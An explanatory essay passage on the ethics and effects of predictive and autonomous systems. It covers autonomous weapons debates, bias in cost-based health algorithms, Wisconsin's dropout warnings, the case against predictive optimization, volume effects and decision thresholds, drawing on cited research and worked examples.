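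Garry Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. Young prefers a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) interprets the original argument as concluding that using such weapons is impermissible, and calls it unsound.

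Purves and colleagues conclude only that there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions. They think other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They grant that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be morally better than an ordinary one, even though it would be selecting whom to kill, which an ordinary landmine does not do.

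Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with the people around the weapon. Arkin hoped that robots would behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was not done in anger. The British commander Herbert Kitchener ran his campaign against Boer guerrillas like a shooting party, with a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam the US military measured progress by counting enemy bodies, which encouraged troops to treat anyone in loose black clothes as a potential enemy.

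Renic and Schwarz explain this using the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who thought that people's inhibitions against violence weaken when an authority approves of it, when the work becomes routine and when they stop seeing the victims as human. They expect autonomous weapons to create all three conditions, because operators will defer to a machine they don't understand, may have only seconds to object, and will see the target as a pattern in the data. They say that using these weapons is not morally close to genocide. A later article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), builds on their work and calls the damage "moral deskilling".

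The history supports only part of this. Many of the people whom US troops killed for the body count in Vietnam weren't fighters, so a system that never mistook a villager for a guerrilla would have spared them. Renic and Schwarz would probably reject the thought experiment. They think that a person's liability to attack in war is often uncertain, that the rules sometimes cover people they shouldn't, and that somebody has to be in a position to notice and hold fire. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) responds to a long critique by Heller.

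Susienka makes a related argument about courts and hospitals. Someone sentenced to life in prison, Susienka argues, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what that means for a human life. An AI system might reach the same sentence as the best judges, but it can't "bear the moral weight" of it. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. One compromise is to let the machine recommend a decision and a judge endorse it, but Susienka doubts that judges would often overrule the machine. A tired judge on the thirtieth case of the day may not bear much moral weight either.

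### The right to decide

A man who is never wrong about who is a burglar would still have no right to lock burglars in his cellar, even if he fed them well and held each one for exactly the prison term a court would have imposed.

The philosopher Seth Lazar develops this thought for AI by separating what people use power for from how they use it and whether they are entitled to it. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar adds that members of a political community must be able to tell whether those in power are acting legitimately and with proper authority. They can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the role software plays in them. Even if a social media company's moderation software enforced its rules perfectly, users could still ask who gave the company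 the right to set the rules of public debate.

People would need explanations even from a system that never erred, to argue that a rule is a bad one or to work out how to comply with it. A critic might answer that explanations mostly help people catch mistakes, which a flawless system doesn't make, but outside a thought experiment, nobody can know that a system never errs unless someone can check.

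The objection doesn't depend on the system making errors, so greater accuracy can't answer it, but political decisions often can. An elected legislature can authorise a system, write its rules and require officials to give reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was largely about who had the authority to set limits, and it could have arisen over a model that never erred.

Some philosophers think no legislature could supply the missing authority for autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who run the same risk of dying and understand what a life is worth. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) also start from individual rights rather than total harm, but they defend the weapons. They mainly ask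 whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and they think some autonomous weapons will.

### If fewer innocent people die

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will see much of this as a luxury. Suppose an army fighting a just war has a fixed list of attacks to carry out, and 40 civilians will die by mistake if soldiers choose the targets but none will if flawless autonomous weapons do. The figures are invented, but the problem is real. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite an estimate that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Anyone who prefers the soldiers because soldiers can act for reasons has to justify the 40 deaths to the victims' families. Asked beforehand, the civilians would all have chosen the weapons, just as every patient at the eye clinic had reason to choose the software.

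Dignity is hard to weigh against the deaths of those 40 bystanders, which matter even to people who aren't consequentialists. Most people accept artillery, although a conscientious gunner who fires a shell at a grid reference 20 miles away doesn't recognise the humanity of anyone in particular. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) therefore puts the burden on those who want a ban, whose arguments must outweigh strong moral reasons in favour of the weapons. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than opponents have admitted, but maintains that such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

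The objection from right reasons can't rule out using the system whatever its benefits, and Purves and colleagues don't claim that it does. It means the benefits must be larger to justify using the system. An army might reasonably decide to keep human judgment if an autonomous weapon would save only one civilian in 10,000 attacks, but that decision is very hard to defend if the weapon would save 40 in a single campaign. Similarly, in Susienka's example of the judge, it is worth something to a defendant that a human being took the decision seriously, but not ten extra wrongful life sentences. Nobody has offered a convincing way to weigh human judgment against such harms, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the cases in between.

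Renic and Schwarz's claim about what autonomous weapons do to armies needs separate treatment because it is partly a prediction, which only evidence about how armies behave can settle. If these weapons make commanders more willing to kill, the comparison of 40 deaths with none leaves out some deaths that a consequentialist should count.

The objection to unjust purposes applies just as strongly to a system that never errs. Consequentialists will usually agree, since the flawless deportation software harms more innocent people than the informers did.

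Punishing people for what they are going to do is a harder case. A consequentialist might jail a future robber to protect his victim if there were no gentler way to stop him. Anyone who thinks punishment must be deserved will refuse however accurate the forecast is, so better accuracy can't settle the disagreement.

The demand for proper authority mostly still applies too, because meeting it seldom leads to deaths. The man with the cellar, for example, could have taken his gift to the police. A government can usually have both an accurate system and a lawful mandate for it, so even someone who cares only about results has little reason to skip the mandate, except perhaps in an emergency.

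## When does a better prediction lead to a better outcome?

Suppose a school board wants fewer students to drop out and buys software that predicts who will. Even if the purpose is good and the board has every right to use the software, better predictions help only if three conditions hold. The target variable must represent what the board cares about, the school must have some way to keep students enrolled, and the predictions must change what the school does for the better. If any condition fails, the software could become perfectly accurate without helping any more students graduate.

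### Predicting the wrong thing

US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help. No database records how much help a person needs, so developers have to predict something that is recorded. One widely used product predicted the cost of a patient's care. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute because sick people usually cost more to treat, and it worked well by some measures of accuracy.

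Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that using predicted cost to decide who gets extra help put Black patients at a disadvantage. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. Of two women with equally bad diabetes, one might have cost her insurer $12,000 last year and the other $8,000 because she struggled to get appointments. Software that predicts both costs to the dollar will put the first woman ahead of the second. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

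A more accurate algorithm would only have brought the scores closer to the true costs, and the bias was in the costs. Changing the target variable helped. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86 percent. But someone had to compare the scores with patients' actual health to find the bias, and a low error rate on cost gave no reason to make that comparison.

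Such substitutions are common. Wang and colleagues mention hiring software that predicts sales figures for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. Arrests stand in for crime in policing, and missed payments stand in for creditworthiness in lending. Some gap between the target variable and the goal is unavoidable, and a small, random gap may do little damage. But the cost of care was a bad stand-in because it understated need much more for one group than for another.

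### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's schools had a better target variable, which was whether a student finished high school on time. From 2012 to 2023 the state's Dropout Early Warning System predicted this for each middle-school student, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores and family income. It labelled each student low, moderate or high risk.

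*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, against 83 percent of the moderate group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80. The scores were too low for everyone, especially white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, white students scored about 35 percent and the others about 60 percent, so a school starting with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first.

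To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk label, a method called regression discontinuity. These students are nearly identical apart from the label, so a gap in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the threshold to include, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. A real 5-point gain would matter a good deal, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

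The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the whole system. It covers only students near the threshold, most of whom were going to graduate anyway, and students just above it were labeled moderate risk, which may have brought them some attention too.

Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. The state ran training and recommended starting with the high-risk group. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never prescribed how schools should act on a score and kept no systematic record of the help students received. Results elsewhere are not very encouraging either. In a 2014 trial, the US Department of Education gave early warning systems to about half of 73 Midwestern schools, chosen at random. After a year, the systems had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year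 trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Even a perfect forecast of which students will drop out doesn't identify which of them can be helped. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, imagines two college students who are equally likely to leave, one because she is failing her courses and the other because he plans to found a company. Tutoring might keep the first student in college but would be wasted on the second.

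Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that Wisconsin needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Within any one school, facts about individual students were only weakly related to who graduated. Adding those facts made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the state could have found an equally suitable group to help by targeting schools and districts with poor graduation rates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "much more actionable". A state can, for example, send money or teacher training to a school.

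That argument assumes help works about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. It would fail for help such as dyslexia support, which benefits only particular students. It also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places like New York City.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Sometimes a prediction changes what people do and makes the outcome worse. In the earlier radiotherapy example, 20 more patients died after the cancer centre adopted its model, and the AUC rose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a model helps patients and becomes less accurate as a result.

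Suppose a medical practice has never prescribed a certain heart drug. Its model divides 200 patients into 100 at high risk of a heart attack and 100 at low risk. Without the drug, 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have heart attacks. The practice then gives the drug to the high-risk group, and only 15 of them do. Here are the two invented cases side by side:

| | Cancer model | Heart model |
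|---|---|---|
| Change in treatment | Fast-growing tumours no longer treated | High-risk patients now treated |
| Deaths or heart attacks in that group, before | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Deaths or heart attacks in that group, after | 80 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Deaths or heart attacks in the other group, before and after | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.56 |

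A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the one that led to 20 deaths and scrap the one that prevented 15 heart attacks. AUC is higher when the two groups' outcomes differ more. The cancer centre widened that difference by making the worse-off group's outcomes even worse, while the heart drug narrowed it. Calibration gets worse in both cases. For example, the heart model's 30 percent forecast for high-risk patients is too high once the drug has halved their risk.

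A rising AUC can also be a good sign. Suppose the practice used to give everyone the drug and adopted the model to spare low-risk patients the side effects. A rise would then mean that these patients had even fewer heart attacks after stopping the drug, so stopping it was right. To interpret a change in AUC, we need to know whom the doctors treated before.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a problem that could last for years. Suppose a hospital stops offering ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10 percent predicted chance of survival, and the model puts patients who have had stem-cell transplants below that threshold. Their survival may get worse because they no longer get ECMO. If the technology then improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*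 adds that doctors lose this chance to learn even when the prediction was right. A patient who would have died on the machine dies without it, and doctors can't tell her case from that of a patient it would have saved.

People may also respond differently to the same kind of prediction. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for setting bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties eased bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

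### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think failures like these are common enough to justify a general presumption against predictive optimization. Their paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, defines this as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individual people and then using the prediction to make decisions about them. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades fits the definition, but one that applies a fixed test-score cut-off or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers does not. The definition also excludes the eye clinic's software, because it detects damage that is already there, and many systems for finding military targets or removing posts.

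They make seven criticisms:

| Criticism | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A judge sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, and the high bail makes reoffending more likely |
| The target variable may not match the goal | Predicting the cost of care instead of illness |
| The training data rarely match the place of use | Some courts used a pretrial tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detained too many people |
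| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Adding 135 more facts about a defendant barely improved on a simple model that used two |
| Technical fixes can't remove unequal error rates between groups | If base rates differ, a calibrated model can't give both groups the same false positive rate |
| A proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many could not get bad data corrected |
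| People adapt to being scored | A proposed kidney transplant score gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have ranked higher |

The unequal error rates follow from arithmetic. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the model flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 40 percent, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent.

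Wang and colleagues checked eight systems against this list, including software for bail, child protection, hiring and loans. They report at least partial evidence of all seven problems in every system. Much of the evidence is circumstantial, drawn from similar products or from their own analysis, and they picked the eight systems because they were widespread and consequential. Developers therefore have good reason to expect these problems, but the result doesn't prove that every such system has all of them.

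Critics usually have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead treat a system as illegitimate until its developer justifies it by answering 27 questions about the seven problems. They would ask for more justification where the stakes are high, where people have little choice, and where the system imposes burdens instead of offering opportunities. A system used to decide whom to jail before trial would therefore need far more justification than one used to choose which holiday adverts people see.

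### Is the human alternative any better?

One reply is that some decisions need only a forecast. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and people already know what umbrellas do, so a better forecast leads to a better decision. Wang and colleagues accept the logic but say they have found no policy problem that fits it. Even for a hip replacement, one of Kleinberg's examples, they think a surgeon needs to know what the operation will change.

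A more serious reply is that human decision-makers fail the same tests. A judge who sets bail by experience is also guessing about the future. She hears about arrests, which may not match crimes, and never learns how the people she jailed would have behaved if released. Her experience comes from one courthouse, she may misjudge some groups more than others, and she can't fully explain her hunches. Defence lawyers can coach their clients to look sorry. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They also cite research on the drawbacks of written rules, which officials rarely test and which interest groups can bend in their own favour.

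Some evidence suggests that software could make better bail decisions than judges. In a 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that algorithmic decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The simulation leaves out how real judges would respond to the scores, and it doesn't settle how much risk justifies jail. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, software could predict risk better than judges do and still jail far too many people.

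The comparison with humans is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban the software and carry on as before, but there are other options. Wang and colleagues suggest simple scoring formulas, fixed categories, lotteries among everyone who qualifies, and practical help, such as getting defendants to court instead of punishing those who seem likely to miss it. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

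The presumption might well have stopped Wisconsin's warnings, since nobody could show that they worked. That seems too strict for a system that probably did some good and whose false positives mostly meant offering help to a student who didn't need it. The presumption seems about right for decisions about jail, where a false positive takes away someone's freedom. A better objection to the Wisconsin system is that the state might have done more good by spending the money on something else.

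### Better predictions or more help?

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) works out when that complaint is justified. An agency has help to offer, such as tutoring, but not enough for everyone. It can pay for better predictions of who will benefit, or it can help more people using the predictions it has.

Let α be the share of the population that the agency can help. Let γ² be the share of the variation in people's benefit that its predictions explain, so that γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. In the simplest model, a small increase in α does γ/α times as much good as an equally small increase in γ. The agency should therefore help more people if

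cost of expanding access / cost of improving prediction < γ / α

Spending on more places does more good than spending on better predictions, unless the places cost so much more that they outweigh the extra benefit. Suppose a tutoring programme has room for 5 percent of students, and its predictions explain 9 percent of the variation. Then the correlation γ is 0.3, and the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6. Adding places for another 1 percent of students is worthwhile as long as it costs less than six times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01.

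The ratio is high when places are scarce because the students just below the cut-off would gain almost as much as those just above it. Adding places lets those students in, while a slightly better model mostly changes which students near the cut-off get in. If the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job, the ratio becomes √*u* / α^(1/*u*), where *u* is the share of variation left unexplained. With the same figures, it is about 26.

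Many public programmes aim to find the people in most need, even if others would benefit more. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study an agency that can interview only some of the population. Suppose it interviews 20 percent of people to find the worst-off 20 percent, using a model that explains a quarter of the variation in how well off people are. By their formula, it finds about 44 percent of them. Improving the model to explain 45 percent of the variation raises that share to about 54 percent. Keeping the old model but interviewing 40 percent of people raises it to about 69 percent. However, doubling the number of interviews could cost far more than improving the model.

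One paper uses a simple model to conclude that better prediction is most valuable when a prediction system explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most current systems fall in between, explaining around 20 percent. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern, even though the data didn't meet the simple model's assumptions.

Waiting for better predictions can also do harm. Suppose 20 families each have a 50 percent chance of eviction every year, and 80 others have a 5 percent chance. A city that spends two years watching who falls behind on rent will learn a lot about each family, but it can expect 15 of the 20 high-risk families to lose their homes in that time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) proves that the city's ranking of the remaining families can even get worse while its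 estimate for each family improves, because the families at greatest risk, who are the easiest to pick out, tend to be evicted first, and those who remain are more alike. High inequality and a large budget both favour acting early. The result is purely mathematical and assumes that a family's risk stays constant until someone helps.

These models apply to programmes that give people something good. Perdomo excludes programmes that can hurt the people they reach, such as invasive medical exams, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. An unnecessary interview at an employment office wastes an hour. But when police stop more people or an army strikes more targets, a false positive can lead to an innocent person being stopped or killed, so a better prediction may be worth a lot of money or a long wait.

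## How can a more accurate system do more harm in total?

The total number of innocent people harmed can rise if the police or the army start acting against many more people, even when better predictions keep some innocent people from being arrested or put on a target list. Total harm depends not only on the error rate, which describes the average decision, but also on the number of decisions and how much evidence people require before they act.

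### Rates and totals

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to decide which families' payments to stop. Last year it stopped 10,000 payments, 10 percent of them by mistake. It then buys better software that cuts the share of mistaken stops to 4 percent. Officials like the new software so much that they check far more families and stop 40,000 payments. The number of payments stopped by mistake rises from 1,000 to 1,600.

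The earlier formula for total harm is the sum of two parts:

wrongful harm = *N* × *e* × *w*

harm from correct decisions = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *c*

If a wrongly stopped payment does one unit of harm, the two years look like this:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Stopped by mistake | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Stopped correctly | 9,000 | 38,400 |
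| Total harm if a correct stop does none | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Total harm if a correct stop does a tenth of a unit | 1,900 | 5,440 |

The error rate has fallen by 60 percent, but 60 percent more families wrongly lose their money. This is the volume effect, the change in total harm from using a system more often or on more people.

The last row covers hardship that error counts omit. A family that wasn't entitled to its payments still has to pay rent when they stop. The agency may be right to stop them, but there is now over four times as much of this hardship. Patty and Penn (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that people don't always want an algorithm to be accurate about them. For example, a defendant whom a court would correctly label high risk would rather it made a mistake.

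A fuller version of the formula would also count the people the system leaves alone. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a separate payoff to each of the four combinations of decision and true outcome, and let the payoffs vary from person to person. This variation matters here because *w* is only an average. If the extra families the agency checks are poorer than the first ones, each mistake does more damage than before.

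The example also assumes that the extra 30,000 stops are new. If clerks had already been stopping those payments, with the same 10 percent error rate, the software would have cut mistakes from 4,000 to 1,600. Anyone who blames a system for a volume effect needs to know whether it added decisions or only took over existing ones.

### How much extra use cancels the gain?

If the error rate halves, the number of errors rises only if use more than doubles. When it falls from 10 to 4 percent, as at the welfare agency, use has to grow more than 2.5 times. Economists would express this as an elasticity. Let η be the percentage rise in use for each 1 percent fall in the error rate. For small changes,

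percentage change in total errors ≈ (η − 1) × percentage fall in the error rate

Total errors fall if η is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. At the welfare agency, η is about 1.5 (log 4 / log 2.5, using the formula for large changes).

If correct decisions also do harm, it takes less extra use to cancel the gain. In the last row of the table, the average harm per decision falls only from 0.19 to 0.136 units, so total harm rises once use grows by more than about 40 percent. The critical value of η is then no longer 1 but

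*e*(*w* − *c*) / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

which is about 0.47 at the agency's starting point. If a correct decision does as much harm as a wrong one, the critical value is zero. Accuracy then does nothing to reduce harm, and any extra use adds to it, as with the software for deporting a minority.

In a well-documented case from around 1990, surgeons began removing gallbladders through small incisions, which was much safer than the open operation. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) used records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. Between 1989 and 1992, deaths per operation fell by a third, from 0.84 to 0.56 percent. But the rate of operations rose by 28 percent, and the total number of deaths didn't change significantly.

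Multiplying the two rates suggests that deaths per resident fell by about 14 percent, so the extra operations offset more than half of the gain, and η was around 0.6. Even this estimate may slightly overstate the new technique's benefit, because its patients tended to be younger and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder. But a count of deaths leaves out the benefits of the extra operations, such as sparing people years of pain. A volume effect can be worthwhile if the people who bear the extra risk also get the benefit. It is also not inevitable, since US veterans' hospitals did more keyhole operations in the early 1990s while the total number of gallbladder operations stayed stable.

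### Coal, cars and the rebound effect

Energy economists have argued about a similar problem since 1865, when Stanley Jevons suggested in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. In *The rebound effect is overplayed*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013) give a modern version, in which someone who buys a more fuel-efficient car drives more. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. If it exceeds 100 percent, energy use rises, which economists call backfire. The welfare agency could have expected 600 fewer mistakes and got 600 more, a rebound of 200 percent.

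Backfire seems uncommon in energy. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) conclude in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* that existing research gives it little support, but add that economists still know little about the effects on whole economies. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, disagrees, and its *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* cites a study that found rebounds well above 100 percent in Malaysia, China, India and Korea. The energy evidence gives no reason to assume that accuracy gains usually backfire, but it shows why people should check whether they do.

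The analogy with driving is imperfect in several ways. A driver pays for the fuel and also enjoys the trip, so extra driving is worth at least something to the person who chose it. The welfare agency's mistakes harm other people, and unless the agency has to compensate them, it has no expense like a fuel bill to discourage extra use of the system.

Extra decisions may also be harder than earlier ones, whereas an extra mile of driving takes about as much petrol as the last. An agency that starts with its strongest cases will find fewer real overpayments as it works down the list, so a larger share of its decisions to stop payments will be mistakes. An error rate measured on the first 10,000 cases may be too low for the next 30,000.

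It is also hard to tell how much of a rise in use was caused by accuracy. Fuel efficiency makes driving cheaper, which explains why people drive more. Accuracy doesn't itself make decisions cheaper, but new software is often faster and cheaper as well as more accurate, and use may rise for those reasons or because of a change in policy. Attributing a change in the number of US strikes in Somalia to accuracy, for example, requires ruling out changes in the war or in the orders. Only the part of the rise caused by accuracy belongs in η, but for someone deciding whether to buy the system, the whole rise matters, whichever feature led to it.

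### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

The number of people harmed also depends on the threshold. Suppose a calibrated score gives a probability *p* that a case is what the organisation is looking for. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

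*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule, under which it can be sensible to act on something that is probably false. For example, a bank may rightly block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because a fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer.

The gardener's bank refused anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of missing payments, which means it treated a bad loan as nine times as costly as refusing a good customer. Suppose the bank also counted what a good customer loses when she is refused, and this doubled the cost of a false positive. The threshold would rise to 2/11, or about 18 percent, and the gardener, at 12 percent, would get her van without any change to the model or its score.

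In this form, the rule sets the cost of correct decisions to zero. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the full version, which subtracts the cost of a correct action from *C*<sub>FN</sub> and the cost of correctly doing nothing from *C*<sub>FP</sub>. If wrongly stopping a payment costs 1 and missing an overpayment costs 4, the threshold is 20 percent. If a correct stop also costs 1, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. An agency that cares about the hardship its correct decisions cause should therefore require stronger evidence before stopping a payment.

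Elkan also shows how counting only errors can distort the total. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to a correct decision. But a bank earns money when it lends to a good customer. Suppose it lends to one good and one bad customer, and refuses one of each. It loses 4 units overall, whereas it would gain 4 by lending to four good customers. The true difference is 8, but the error costs differ by only 6. The threshold for refusing a loan is one in six either way, so a bank could set it correctly and still miscalculate the total.

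Organisations don't always choose a threshold deliberately. The popular machine-learning library scikit-learn uses 50 percent by default, which amounts to treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Its documentation says this default is "most likely not optimal".

### More people over the same threshold

Accuracy doesn't appear anywhere in the rule. It still affects how many people end up above the threshold. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people, a base rate of 5 percent, have done what an agency is looking for, and that the threshold is 50 percent. An uninformative score gives everyone 5 percent, so the agency flags nobody. A perfect score gives the 500 people 100 percent and everyone else zero, so the agency flags 500. A middling score might give 400 people a 60 percent chance and everyone else about 2.7 percent:

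| Score | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| Middling | 400 | 160 | 260 | 4.2% |
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The middling score is calibrated and more accurate than the uninformative one. It also leads the agency to act against 160 innocent people, up from none. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, total harm falls from 500 units to 420. If wrongly flagging someone is five times as bad as missing someone, the total rises from 500 to 1,060. In that case the threshold should have been 83 percent, and the middling score would have flagged nobody at that level.

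For a fixed set of cases, a decision-maker who follows the rule can't do worse on average with more information, because they could always ignore it. But this guarantee covers only the losses counted in setting the threshold. An agency that counts only its own losses from mistakes can gain from a more accurate score while the people it deals with end up worse off.

A more accurate score can also lead to less action. Airports search everyone because missing a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent passenger, which puts the threshold for a search below the base rate, or at least below any risk that staff can confidently rule out. With a score that could reliably tell passengers apart, staff could let most of them through without a search. As a rule of thumb, better scores lead to more action where an organisation with no score would leave everyone alone, and to less where it would act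 against everyone.

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed threshold, but in practice organisations move it, as British police did when they reversed a stricter setting for face matching. A lower threshold produces more flags, but people may then take each one less seriously. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges using a pretrial risk score. Lowering the score's threshold made the tool recommend jail more often but reduced its measured effect on judges' decisions. This result depends on how the simulation assumes judges respond, so it is a reason to measure how real judges behave but only weak evidence of what they do.

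### Less crime or fewer people in jail

An organisation can also choose how to use a gain in accuracy. For example, in the bail simulation mentioned earlier, from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the same algorithm could reduce either crime or jailing.

Suppose a city jails 10,000 defendants a year before trial, and those it releases commit 1,000 crimes. At the upper end of the simulation's estimates, the city could use the algorithm to cut crimes to 753 while still jailing 10,000 people, or to jail only 5,810 people with crimes still at 1,000. It could also choose something in between, or jail 12,000 people to reduce crime further. The algorithm would be equally accurate in every case. People who support the software because it could reduce jailing are relying on a policy promise that somebody has to make separately.

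Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate it. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, which means strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behavior of people whom lenient judges release therefore gives some evidence about those whom strict judges jail. The simulated gains held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and were possible while reducing racial disparities. But the simulation left out how judges would respond to the scores.

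### What a risk score does to the person reading it

A risk score might change a decision by changing how risky someone seems, as people usually hope it will. It might also change how much risk the decision-maker is willing to accept. Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

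Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people online and showed them profiles of criminal defendants or applicants for home improvement loans. Some participants estimated the risk each defendant or applicant posed, while others decided whether to jail the defendant before trial or refuse the loan. About half of each group also saw a model's risk score. Green and Chen used the first group's estimates to work out how risky each defendant or applicant probably seemed to the second group, because asking the second group directly would have made them think about risk.

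In the loan experiment, the scores improved people's predictions from 0.75 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also made applicants seem safer, lowering their average estimated risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Even so, participants refused about as many loans with the scores as without them. In effect, people who saw the scores turned applicants down on weaker evidence. An applicant who seemed to have a 30 percent risk of default had an 18.8 percent chance of refusal from participants with scores, compared with 8.7 percent from participants without them.

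Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the scores had improved predictions and changed nothing else. Refusals would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 percent. With the new caution included, they rose to 23.2 percent. This matters because governments offer such loans to help people who can't get affordable ones from banks, often because they look risky.

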